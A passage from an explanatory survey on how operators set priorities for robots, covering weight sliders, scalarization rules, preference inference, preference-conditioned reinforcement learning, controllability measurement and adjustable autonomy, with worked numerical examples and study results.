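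Comparing two objectives at a time is easier than weighting several at once, but the answers may be inconsistent. An operator could make the first two of these comparisons and then say that time and safety matter equally, and the software would have to use weights that match none of the answers exactly. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three for three objectives to fifteen for six.

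A map next to the sliders shows the best route for the current weights and, in other colours, the routes that would be best if only time, only safety or only privacy counted. A table lists how each route scores on each objective, with the best scores in bold. Below it, a short text gives a contrastive explanation, for example that the robot rejected the quickest route, even though time had the highest weight, because the differences in safety and privacy were larger. The text also names the places on the map where the routes split or rejoin.

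Seven people tried the dashboard on a map with 6 locations and then on one with 37. They first guessed which route would be best for a given set of weights and then used the tool to find out. In earlier interviews without the tool, nobody could correctly explain why a route was best unless only one objective counted. With the tool, explanations improved from task to task.

All seven found it helpful to see the best route and compare it with others. Only four found the written explanation helpful, and two found it unhelpful. Four found the list of important places unhelpful, although participants in the earlier interviews had called it crucial. People are evidently not very good at predicting which explanations they will use, so designers should test even the features that users ask for.

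Four of the seven had taken part in those interviews and so had helped to design the tool they were judging. None worked as a robot operator, and there was no comparison group. The tasks went only from weights to routes, so they did not test whether people would arrive at weights that matched their own preferences.

### One slider, two routes

*What Impact Do My Preferences Have?* includes an example showing that a slider may have little effect. A robot can take a shorter route with more collisions or a longer one with more intrusions. OBJUST divides each cost by the lowest available cost for that objective, so 1 is the best possible value. The table gives the original costs, with the scaled ones in brackets.

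| Route | Travel time | Collisions | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 3.414 (1) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Longer | 4 (1.172) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |

Suppose the operator changes the weight on collisions, w, and keeps the other two weights equal, so that each is (1 − w)/2. The total costs are then:

shorter route: (1 − w)/2 · (1 + 1) + 2w = 1 + w

longer route: (1 − w)/2 · (1.172 + 2) + w = 1.586 − 0.586w

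The robot takes the route with the lower total. The totals are equal when w is 0.586/1.586, or about 0.37. Below that the robot takes the shorter route, and above it the longer one. An operator who starts from equal weights, with w at 0.33, can change the route by moving the slider slightly. Moving it further, from 0.37 to 1, doesn't change the route again.

With more routes available, the slider changes the route at more points, but often at fewer than an operator would expect. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, tried 200 random sets of weights on each of four planning problems. The weighted sum produced only 6 to 22 distinct paths per problem. These paths may also be unevenly spread, because a small change in the weights can alter one objective greatly and another hardly at all. *Error-Bounded Approximation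 of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) describes how to choose sets of weights so that the resulting behaviours are evenly spaced. A designer could give the slider one stop for each of these sets, so that every move changed something the operator could see.

### Compromises that no weighting can reach

A slider that sets the weights in a weighted sum may be unable to select the route the operator wants, however finely it can be adjusted. Suppose a robot has three Pareto-optimal routes, with scores for speed and safety of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), where higher is better. If the weight on speed is w and the weight on safety is 1 − w, their totals are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the middle route never wins. An operator who wants a moderately quick and moderately safe route could try every slider position and see only the two extremes.

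The Adverb Palette's cosine rule does find the middle option. An even mix points in the same direction as (0.4, 0.4), so the cosine is 1, compared with 0.71 for each extreme. The rule picks the middle option for any mix with between about 29 and 71 percent speed.

This happens with real maps too. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, planned paths through a cluttered indoor space, trading length against distance from obstacles. The paths that ran between the obstacles were balanced compromises, but the weighted sum never found them. With 2,000 random sets of weights, it found 15 distinct Pareto optimal paths, while a *weighted maximum* found 69.

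The weighted maximum also multiplies each cost by its weight, but it counts only the largest result. The robot takes the path where that result is smallest. Subtracting the three options' scores from 1 gives costs of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted costs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the robot takes the middle option. Wilde and colleagues explain that, with a small extra term to break ties, every Pareto optimal option wins for some set of weights.

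The drawback is computing time. In a simulated kitchen, an exact search for a robot arm's best path averaged 1,048 seconds, far too long for someone waiting for a map to update. Kalavadia and colleagues cut this to 2.7 seconds with an approximate method whose paths were about 1 percent worse. The Adverb Palette avoids the wait by computing its set of paths before the operator starts mixing.

The lack of a middle option matters for a single delivery, or whenever each trip has to be acceptable in itself. Over many trips, the robot could alternate between the extremes and average 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than the middle option's 0.4. But that average doesn't help someone who encounters the robot on a fast, careless trip.

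The cosine rule also has a weakness, because it compares proportions and ignores amounts. A fourth option with scores of (0.9, 0.35) would give up 0.05 of safety compared with the middle option and gain 0.5 of speed, which most people would consider an excellent trade. If the operator asked for an even mix, the cosine rule would still select the middle option, (0.4, 0.4), because its proportions match the request exactly. A weighted sum with equal weights would select the fourth option.

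### The same setting under different rules

OBJUST's two routes show how much depends on the scale and the rule behind the slider. On the Adverb Palette's scale, the shorter route scores (1, 0, 1) for time, collisions and intrusion, and the longer one scores (0, 1, 0). The saving in travel time, which was only 0.172 on OBJUST's scale, now counts as a full point. If the operator again keeps the weights on time and intrusion equal, the robot switches to the longer route at these points:

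| Scale | Rule | Collision weight at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| OBJUST | weighted sum | 0.37 |
| Adverb Palette | cosine | 0.41 |
| Adverb Palette | weighted sum | 0.50 |

With the slider at 0.4, the robot takes the longer route with fewer collisions under OBJUST's method and the shorter route under the other two methods. An operator who switched dashboards and kept the same setting could get a less cautious robot without warning.

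The numbers also differ in meaning. In a weighted sum, a weight is an exchange rate, so doubling the weight on collisions doubles the delay the robot will accept to avoid one. In the Adverb Palette, a proportion describes the balance of the result. In a weighted maximum, a higher weight makes an objective more likely to determine a route's score. A label such as "safety: 40%" could mean any of these, so a dashboard should also show the routes and how each performs on the objectives next to the setting.

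### Limits and rankings

Operators may prefer to set a limit, such as telling the robot to be as quick as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions below 0.2. The planner then discards every route that breaks the limit and takes the fastest of the rest. Operators can use limits to reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. In the example with three options, if safety must be at least 0.4, the first option drops out and the robot takes (0.4, 0.4) because it is faster than (0, 1).

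A limit also has the advantage of using units that people can check. But it is all-or-nothing, like the goals in Eifler and colleagues' system. It can rule out a route with 0.21 expected collisions even if that route would save ten minutes. As with those goals, it may also be impossible to meet several limits at once. OBJUST's data model allows limits, but work on it so far has concentrated on weights.

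With a *strict ranking*, the robot optimizes the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. This suits an operator who would never trade safety for speed. But exact ties between routes are rare, so the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice. If avoiding collisions ranks first, a route with 0.200 expected collisions beats one with 0.201, even if it takes an hour longer. A designer can soften this by treating small differences as ties, but someone then has to set the threshold.

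Rankings work better for robot arms with more joints than a task needs. Such an arm can hold its gripper exactly where the main task requires while moving its elbow out of the way, so the lower-ranked task doesn't interfere with the higher one. Engineers call such a ranking a stack of tasks. *Learning Stack-of-Tasks Management for Redundant Robots* (2025) combines rankings with weights. Users type in weights for accuracy, safety, manipulability (how freely the arm can move from its current position) and speed, and the software uses them to learn how to manage the stack.

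### Letting the robot infer the weights

If people find weights hard to set, the robot could work them out from what people do. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 54 students at the University of Michigan. In a simulated mission, each participant searched 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a software agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a participant who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health, so the best choice depended on how much the participant valued health compared with time.

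The agent estimated this weight from the participant's choices. It started with a probability for every possible weight and updated the probabilities after each site. To do so, it needed a model of how people respond to advice. It assumed that a person either follows the recommendation out of trust or decides independently:

probability of accepting = t + (1 − t) · q

Here t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that someone with a given weight would have chosen the same action anyway.

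A made-up example shows how the update works. The agent recommends going in unprotected and assigns equal probability to the participant putting time first or health first. Deciding alone, a person who puts time first would go in unprotected 90 percent of the time, and a person who puts health first would do so 10 percent of the time. If trust is 0.6, the first person would accept the recommendation 96 percent of the time and the second 64 percent. Accepting raises the probability that the participant puts time first from 50 to only 60 percent, while refusing raises the probability that they put health first from 50 to 90 percent.

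A robot learns far more about an operator's value weights when the operator refuses its advice than when they accept it. This is a problem for supervision because an operator with automation bias rarely refuses. The robot learns slowly from such an operator, and each acceptance moves its estimate towards weights that would justify its own advice.

Bhat and colleagues compared an agent that adopted the inferred weight with two that kept their own. When the agents started with no information about people's preferences, average trust was 0.65 with the adaptive agent and 0.42 and 0.45 with the others. Participants also followed the adaptive agent's advice more often, at about 36 of the 40 sites compared with 28 or 29, and reported a lower workload. When the agents started with a good estimate based on earlier participants, adapting had no significant benefit. Participants said they would rely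 on the adaptive agent less than on the one that did not learn, perhaps because the adaptive agent was less predictable.

Participants felt that they had performed better with the adaptive agent, but their scores did not differ significantly between agents in either experiment. The results therefore do not establish that team performance also improved, as a University of Michigan news article, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, reported. More trust and agreement without measurably better results are not clearly good for oversight.

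Matching the robot's weights to the operator's may not be enough to earn trust. In the simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), mismatched weights reduced trust mainly when threats were common. But trust could also stay low when the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The robot chose its actions based on what was likely to happen, while the person judged them by what did happen, so when no threat appeared, the precautions usually looked like a waste of time.

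A robot can also learn weights by showing people two paths and asking which they prefer, as in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The software samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best path for each, and asks about the pair whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It can also test hypothetical changes to the surroundings, such as gravel in place of grass, to bring out a preference that the real map would not reveal.

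In a study with 25 people, six questions per task were enough to recover the intended preferences quite well. The median correlation between inferred and intended scores was 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. As in the Adverb Palette study, the researchers told participants what to prefer. Tung and colleagues also assume a weighted sum, so a robot that learned the weights perfectly could still be unable to choose the middle option.

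With these questions, the software decides what the person needs to clarify. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which part of the task it has not understood, such as keeping a mug of coffee away from electronics, and asks the person to guide its arm through a demonstration of only that part. The explanation at least shows the person where the robot's model of their preferences is incomplete, which a list of inferred weights would not.

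*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people state their wishes in ordinary language. One model describes the scene from the robot's camera. A language model turns a request such as "keep clear of me" into a written rule for that kind of situation, and another turns the rules into four weights, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A learned policy takes these weights as input. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed requirements, so the language model is supposed to reject requests that conflict with them.

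The written rules are easier to check than a row of numbers. In a study with 24 people, rules from the better of two language models scored 6.35 out of 7 for being easy to interpret. But participants did not see a robot act on the rules, and a clear rule can still produce the wrong weights. In a separate test on 27 scenes, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.10 for the best language model to 0.44 for the worst. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current ones would probably do better. The whole process took about 19 seconds, during which the robot kept driving with its old weights.

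Requests can also have side effects. When Sethuraman and colleagues told a real robot in a kitchen to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. Someone who only wanted more space might not want the robot to slow down that much. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), in which people type corrections to a robot's movements, checks for this problem with a questionnaire item on whether the robot wrongly changed parts of the task that were already correct.

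Inferred preferences can also go out of date or contradict each other. The Michigan agent treated a person's priorities as fixed throughout a mission, but someone running out of time may well start taking more risks. Sethuraman and colleagues' system can update its rules, but when a new request contradicts an old one, the language model decides which rule to delete. They acknowledge that the robot should ask the user in such cases.

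## Whether the robot's behaviour follows the setting

When an operator moves a slider, a planner can solve the problem again with the new weights. A robot that learned to move by reinforcement learning usually needs retraining, because its designers combine its rewards into a weighted sum before training starts, and those weights shape what it learns. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) needed about five days to train a controller for a two-legged robot, so retraining whenever an operator changes a priority is impractical.

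A *preference-conditioned policy* avoids this by taking the weights as an input, along with the robot's sensor readings, so one trained network can behave in many different ways. But the network can also learn to ignore the weights, so someone has to measure whether the robot's behaviour follows them.

### How one network learns many compromises

Training consists of a very large number of short practice runs, usually in simulation. At the start of each run, the software draws random weights that add up to 1 and keeps them until the run ends. The network receives these weights at every step and chooses the robot's movements. The simulator then returns a list (vector) of rewards, one for each objective.

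A second network, needed only during training, predicts the future reward for each objective. Comparing its predictions with what happened gives an *advantage* for each objective, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. The software combines these advantages using the weights for that run:

A = w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + w₃·A₃ + …

Training makes the action more likely in similar situations with similar weights if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

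Suppose a long stride turns out better than expected for speed (+2) and worse for stability (−1). With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on stability, A is 1.4, so the robot learns to take long strides. With the weights reversed, A is −0.4, so it learns to avoid them. The network can learn different behaviour for each setting because it receives the weights as input.

Alegre and colleagues used seven weights, including ones for joint angles, velocity and smoothness. When their robot's joints jittered during a dance, they raised the weight on smoothness and the jitter decreased. A double pirouette was harder. It needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end, and finding the right values took about a day. This kind of tuning suits an engineer preparing a performance, but an operator could hardly adjust seven sliders this way during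 a mission.

### Measuring whether a weight works

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define *controllability* as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. They measure it separately for each objective, using Spearman's rank correlation. A tester runs the policy with many sets of weights, ranks the runs by the weight on one objective, ranks them again by the result on that objective, and compares the two rankings. With n settings and no ties, the correlation is

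ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means that a higher weight always gave a better result, 0 means there was no such relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always gave a worse result.

Suppose a tester sets the weight on keeping away from people to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the robot's average distance from them is 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5 metres. The third and fourth distances are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

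Most researchers report other scores, and a policy can do well on these even if it ignores the weights. The most common is *hypervolume*, the size of the region of results that at least one of the policy's outcomes matches or beats. Suppose three settings of the weights produce speed and safety scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). The hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 0.48. If a programmer swapped the two weights, so that asking for speed produced safety, the hypervolume would still be 0.48, because it does not depend on which setting produced which outcome. A policy that ignored the weights and always scored (0.8, 0.8) would have a higher hypervolume, 0.64.

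*Expected utility* has a similar flaw. For each set of weights, it counts the outcome that suits those weights best, even if the robot only produces that outcome at another setting. *Cosine similarity* compares each set of weights with the result the robot produces at that setting, but a policy that always balances the values can still score well, just as a person who left the Adverb Palette untouched could score 82 percent.

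De las Heras Molins and colleagues demonstrated the problem in three computer games, so their results are not direct evidence about robots. In each game, they compared a preference-conditioned agent with two kinds of agent that never received the weights, using the best agent of each kind. In a battle-arena game, an agent without the weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, against 0.37 for the preference-conditioned agent, and a higher expected utility. In Snake, an agent without the weights again had the larger hypervolume and tied on cosine similarity. The preference-conditioned agent led on all three scores only in Tetris.

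The rank correlations for the preference-conditioned agents were much more informative:

| Game | Objective | Correlation between weight and result |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eating other snakes' remains | −0.655 |
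| Battle arena | Gaining experience | 0.737 |
| Battle arena | Avoiding death | 0.520 |
| Battle arena | Destroying towers | 0.056 |

In Tetris, all three weights worked as intended. In Snake, the agent earned less from eating remains when that goal had a higher weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward was badly designed. Another possible reason is that the weights share a fixed total, so putting more weight on eating remains leaves less on staying alive, and the snake may die before it eats much.

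An average would have hidden these differences. One of the battle-arena agent's three controls worked fairly well and another did almost nothing, but a reader who saw only their average of 0.44 might think all three were mediocre.

Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a slider that moved a robot one millimetre further from people at each step would score a perfect 1. A high score also doesn't show that the behaviour changes gradually. The collision slider in the two-route OBJUST example would score about 0.84 over its full range, although it changes the route only once, at about 0.37.

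### A walking robot with three weights

In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a preference-conditioned policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The operator can set three weights. *Tracking* rewards the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speeds. *Stability* penalises bouncing, rocking and tilting. *Efficiency* penalises high forces in the joints and abrupt movements.

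The simulation test covered 100 sets of weights, each run on 1,024 copies of the robot for 20 seconds with disturbances. The correlation between weight and result was 0.927 for efficiency, 0.829 for stability and 0.775 for tracking, with a mean of 0.843, so all three weights worked in the intended direction. Even a very good policy might not reach 1, because the result for one objective also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two.

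Of the 100 settings, 67 were *non-dominated*, or Pareto optimal among the settings tested. For each of the other 33, an operator could have gained something at no loss by choosing a different setting. Many of the 67 were nearly alike. When Mousa and colleagues disregarded differences of up to 1 percent, 37 settings remained, and at 3 percent only 14 did. They take this as a sign that the policy covers the range of compromises densely. It also suggests that an operator would notice far fewer distinct behaviours than the slider has positions.

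The simulated robots fell in 7.5 percent of runs on average, mostly near the extreme settings. In training, no weight was below 0.1, because a robot with no reward for following commands may not learn to walk. The 100 test settings included weights outside the training range. A slider from 0 to 1 would also let the operator choose such weights, so a designer might sensibly limit it to the training range of 0.1 to 0.8.

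### What happened on the real robot

Mousa and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Go2 without further training. They tried a balanced setting, with a third of the weight on each objective, and three settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. In one test, the robot received the same recorded commands at every setting. In the other two, a person drove it with a joystick, fast in one and slowly in the other. They ran five trials for each combination of setting and test, 60 in all.

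The table shows how the results changed relative to the balanced setting. Lower is better on every measure.

| Setting | Measure | Recorded commands | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Energy per metre | −18% | −30% | −11% |
| Tracking | Position error | −24% | −26% | −39% |
| Tracking | Velocity error | +11% | +72% | +32% |
| Stability | Largest body tilt | −19% | −59% | −9% |
| Stability | Velocity error | −4% | +92% | +564% |

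The efficiency setting saved energy in every test, and the stability setting always reduced the largest tilt. Mousa and colleagues highlight the biggest improvements, which all come from the joystick tests, where the driver may have steered somewhat differently each time. In tests with identical commands, the improvements were about 18 to 24 percent.

The tracking setting is harder to judge. Raising it reduced the position error but increased the velocity error in all three tests, even though the tracking reward is based on velocity and does not include position. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the robot responded more aggressively to changes in the commands, which reduced its drift over time but made it somewhat less accurate from moment to moment. That is plausible, but an operator who raised "tracking" to make the robot keep to a commanded speed would have made it do so less accurately.

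At slow speed, the stability setting had an oddly high velocity error of 2.203 metres per second, compared with 0.332 for the balanced setting. No command in training had exceeded 1 metre per second in any one direction. Yet the stability setting's position error was only slightly higher, at 0.93 metres compared with 0.88. The velocity measure squares each error before averaging, so a few brief lurches might explain why only the velocity error was so large. Mousa and colleagues offer the more general explanation that speed control and tilt control can fail in different ways when the robot is almost standing still. The stability setting also had the smallest tilt of the four settings in this test, so a dashboard showing only tilt would have made it look successful.

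In the fast test, the robot's position error was smaller with the stability setting (0.92 metres) than with the tracking setting (1.19 metres). An operator who wanted the robot to stay on course at speed might therefore have done better with the stability setting, even though the tracking setting sounds more relevant. The robot also used 60 percent more energy per metre with the tracking setting than with the balanced one.

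Four settings with five trials each can show that the robot's behaviour changes, but not how it changes across a slider's full range. Mousa and colleagues also kept the weights fixed during each trial, so the results don't show what happens when an operator moves a slider while the robot is walking. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights during a game of Tetris, and after a short delay the agent began rotating pieces more often. A similar delay in a robot could lead an impatient operator to move the slider too far.

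### Reward terms the operator cannot change

The Go2's reward also includes terms without a slider. They encourage the robot to lift each foot for at least half a second, use all four feet evenly and stay close to a normal posture. In training, the total reward at each step is

u = w₁·tracking + w₂·stability + w₃·efficiency + fixed terms

so the weights never multiply the fixed terms. Mousa and colleagues left these out of the operator's reach because they are requirements for walking at all. Few operators have a view on how long a foot should stay in the air, and every additional slider makes the others harder to understand.

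They also tested the alternatives in simulation:

| Treatment of the extra terms | Mean correlation | Falls | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.741 | 6.0% | 0.693 |
| Removed | 0.638 | 13.1% | 0.906 |
| Merged into the three objectives | 0.699 | 16.5% | 0.626 |
| Given a fourth weight | 0.447 | 21.8% | 0.512 |

Giving the operator a fourth weight made the robot less controllable and more than three times as likely to fall. Removing the terms produced the largest hypervolume, so a designer who chose a policy by hypervolume alone would have picked that version. But it more than doubled the falls, and the robot no longer walked properly when efficiency had a high weight.

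In another experiment with a similar result, Mousa and colleagues gave the network a small bonus in training for moving differently when the weights differed, so that it would not ignore them. Making the bonus ten times larger raised the hypervolume from 0.66 to 0.85 but lowered the mean correlation from 0.79 to 0.48. The larger bonus seems to have made the robot's behaviour more varied without making it follow the operator's wishes.

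### Robots that have no weights

Vision-language-action models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. If nobody has written down separate rewards for speed and care, there may be no weight for a slider to change. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) sorts the ways of giving such robots a preference into retraining them, changing their prompt, and adding a layer of explicit rules or plans. Some researchers also intervene directly in the network's internal activity.

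Retraining can change a robot's behaviour a lot, but an operator can't wait for it in the middle of a job. In *PrefPI* (2026), feedback on 400 simulated attempts made a robot about 25 to 38 percent faster, although pushing for still more speed reduced its success rate by 20 to 30 percent. A real robot became 1.83 times as fast, and its success rate stayed above 90 percent.

A faster option is to put labels in the prompt. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from good and bad demonstrations, each labelled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. The user can then include the same kinds of labels in a prompt to request a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. The software can also strengthen a label's effect by comparing the movements the model would make with and without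 it and exaggerating the difference.

These labels could become sliders, but they describe how an attempt should turn out, not how to trade one objective against another. Ai and colleagues always asked for the highest quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end for each task. Their results therefore show that the labels improve performance, but not what happens at intermediate settings. The researchers also note that faster demonstrations often contained fewer mistakes, so an operator who asked for a slower attempt, hoping for more care, might get one with more mistakes.

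In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people choose the objectives in their own words. People compare pairs of the robot's attempts on qualities such as speed or carefulness, and software uses these judgements to score every attempt on each quality. The robot's policy takes the scores as inputs, so the user can later ask for a different combination of scores without retraining the policy. Unlike weights, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so the user can request the highest speed and the greatest care together, even if the robot can't deliver both. Scores outside the range seen in training may also give poor results, so Torne and colleagues put each quality on a standard scale.

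In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) look for units in the robot's network whose effect is associated with a word such as "slow", then hold the activity of those units at a chosen strength while the robot works. The strength is a number, so an operator could in principle set it with a slider.

On a real robot arm, the interventions worked in only one direction. Intervening on the "low" units produced the lowest movements and on the "slow" units the slowest, but "high" and "fast" gave much the same results as no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm made only its normal movements while the software recorded what it would have done with each intervention, so the slower movement was a prediction. Adding the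 word to the prompt had a weaker effect than intervening on the units. Häon and colleagues also warn that the same group of units may stand for both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that the units' meaning can shift between models and tasks.

Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. In one example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a robot told to "move right" could reach for either a carrot or a cube. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a method that searches for wording that produces the desired behaviour. The method also sets a statistical limit on how often the new wording makes things worse, but this limit holds only in conditions like those used to calibrate it.

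A control that works may also stop working after an update. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow commands such as placing an object in the centre or the corner of a tray, or grasping it high or low. On a new task, it followed the placement command 80 percent of the time and the grasping command 88 percent. After further training on 100 demonstrations of the new task, it followed them 52 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, about as often as a robot that ignored the commands. The demonstrations included both styles, but had no labels connecting them to the commands.

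Meanwhile, the robot's success rate rose from 67 to 69 percent on the placement task and from 85 to 95 percent on the grasping task. Anyone who checked only task completion would have approved the update. When software labelled the new demonstrations first, the robot followed the commands 83 and 90 percent of the time.

The same thing happened with a real robot arm that pushed bowls and played billiards. After ordinary further training, it completed the task in 36 of 40 trials but followed the requested style in only 21. With the added labels, it completed the task in 38 trials and followed the style in 37. All of these commands were choices between two styles, so the experiments don't show whether a robot could follow a scale with steps in between.

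### What a dashboard should show about its controls

A dashboard should show what each control did in tests as well as what it is meant to do. The clearest way is a *response curve*, a graph with the setting along the bottom and the measured result up the side. The graph should mark the current setting and show how much the results varied between trials. Where the curve is flat, moving the slider does nothing, and where it steps suddenly, a small move has a large effect. If the curve slopes in the wrong direction, the control does the opposite of what it is meant to do, like the one for eating remains in Snake.

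The dashboard should show results in units that people can check, such as energy per metre or distance from people, and put side effects next to the intended effect. For the Go2's stability control at slow speed, the operator would see that the largest tilt fell by 9 percent while the velocity error rose more than sixfold. The dashboard also needs separate curves for different conditions, since the same control reduced the tilt by 59 percent at high speed.

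Testing seven settings for each of three controls on a real robot, in three conditions with five trials each, would take 315 trials, more than five times as many as Mousa and colleagues ran. Simulation could supply most of the points and trials on the real robot could check a few of them, as long as the dashboard shows which points were simulated and which were measured. The dashboard should also mark any part of the slider that lies outside the robot's training. If a control works in only one direction, like Häon and colleagues' "slow" units, the slider should run only from normal to slow.

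Each curve should carry a date and a software version. After an update like the one Hong and colleagues studied, the dashboard should mark the old curves as out of date until someone repeats the tests, because the update may have unintentionally turned the control into a placebo. The software can also compare the curve with the robot's current behaviour. If the operator asks for more distance from people and the robot stays as close as before, the dashboard should report that the control is not working as expected.

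## Putting cooperation and autonomy on a scale

A dashboard can also have a slider with "cooperation" at one end and "autonomy" at the other. A robot set to cooperation asks people what they want, waits for the answer and does as they say, while one set to autonomy does the job without asking. This slider affects who picks the robot's route, whereas weighting an objective such as speed affects which route the robot takes.

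An autonomy setting that is too high is harder to notice than a safety setting that is too low. When safety is too low, the robot drives closer to obstacles, and the operator can see this and turn safety back up. When autonomy is too high, the robot stops presenting choices, so the operator loses chances to notice the mistake. Errors in the other weights also matter more, because the robot applies them without checking with the operator.

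### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean acting without being told how, as when a robot sent to fetch a towel works out its own route. It can mean acting without asking, as when the robot decides by itself that someone needs a towel. It can also mean the freedom of the person the robot serves to run their own life.

Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, distinguish two kinds of robot autonomy. In the first, the robot chooses its own steps but always follows orders. In the second, the robot acts without asking and has its own goals. It weighs an order against other considerations and may refuse it.

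In care homes, autonomy usually means the resident's freedom. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), every group, including residents and relatives, associated autonomy with residents making their own decisions and acting on them. One relative wanted the robot to "motivate but not decide". The groups ranked autonomy above care, so the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go to therapy. But safety could come first, for example if staff would not be able to find the resident afterwards. Jenkins and Draper (2015) argue that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the long term. A single number for the resident's freedom could not distinguish short-term from long-term autonomy.

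### One dial on a care robot

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps older people with their medication. Some people may only need a spoken reminder, while someone with dementia may need a robot that moves around the house and does more by itself. Suppose the robot's operator, a care worker, turns up a dial marked "autonomy". The table shows four changes this might make.

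| What the robot now does | Acts without being told how | Acts without asking | Resident's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its own way to the bedroom | more | same | same |
| Brings a drink when the resident wants one, without staff approval | same | more | more |
| Enters the bedroom without the resident's permission | same | more | less |
| Decides when the resident should go to bed | same | more | less |

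A resident gains freedom when the robot no longer needs a care worker's permission, but loses it when the robot no longer needs the resident's. The dial's label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

People may also want different settings at different moments. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication.

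Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied a feeding robot with three levels of autonomy in a Barcelona hospital. With the simplest version, the patient pressed a button for each stage of a spoonful. The second version responded to the patient's face, for instance by offering food when the mouth opened. The third also spoke, and could prompt the patient to keep eating. Nine patients with severely limited movement each used one version for five meals.

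The researchers noticed no difference between the versions in how the meals went. But only three patients tried each version, and none tried more than one, so the study could easily have missed a difference. None of the versions let patients choose their food, because the robot could only handle certain textures. One patient, for example, asked for custard and got fat-free yogurt. This shows that a robot can become more autonomous without giving patients more choice over what they eat. Yet patients said the robot was good for their autonomy, which Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute partly to the people around the robot and the care they gave.

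Who programs the robot may matter more to people than how independently it acts. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of control on a five-point scale. The table shows the differences in ratings, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Robot | Rating relative to a robot the user drives |
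|---|---|
| Acts alone, taught by the user | −0.87 |
| Acts alone, programmed by the manufacturer | −1.88 |
| Driven remotely by a hired professional | −2.00 |

People felt about as little control over a robot driven by a stranger as over a fully autonomous one. They felt much more control over a robot they had taught themselves, although it also acted alone. But participants were told that users could take over the taught robot with a controller if they were unhappy with it, and were not told this about the fully autonomous robot, so the controller may explain some of the difference. Participants gave more priority to keeping control when the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies. They were all aged 18 to 34 and rated robots they had never used.

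### Letting the operator set the level

A robot has *adjustable autonomy* if people can change how much it decides alone while it is working. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) built an early version for two wheeled robots, described in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*. The operator switched between five modes from a laptop. The table shows all but the dormant mode.

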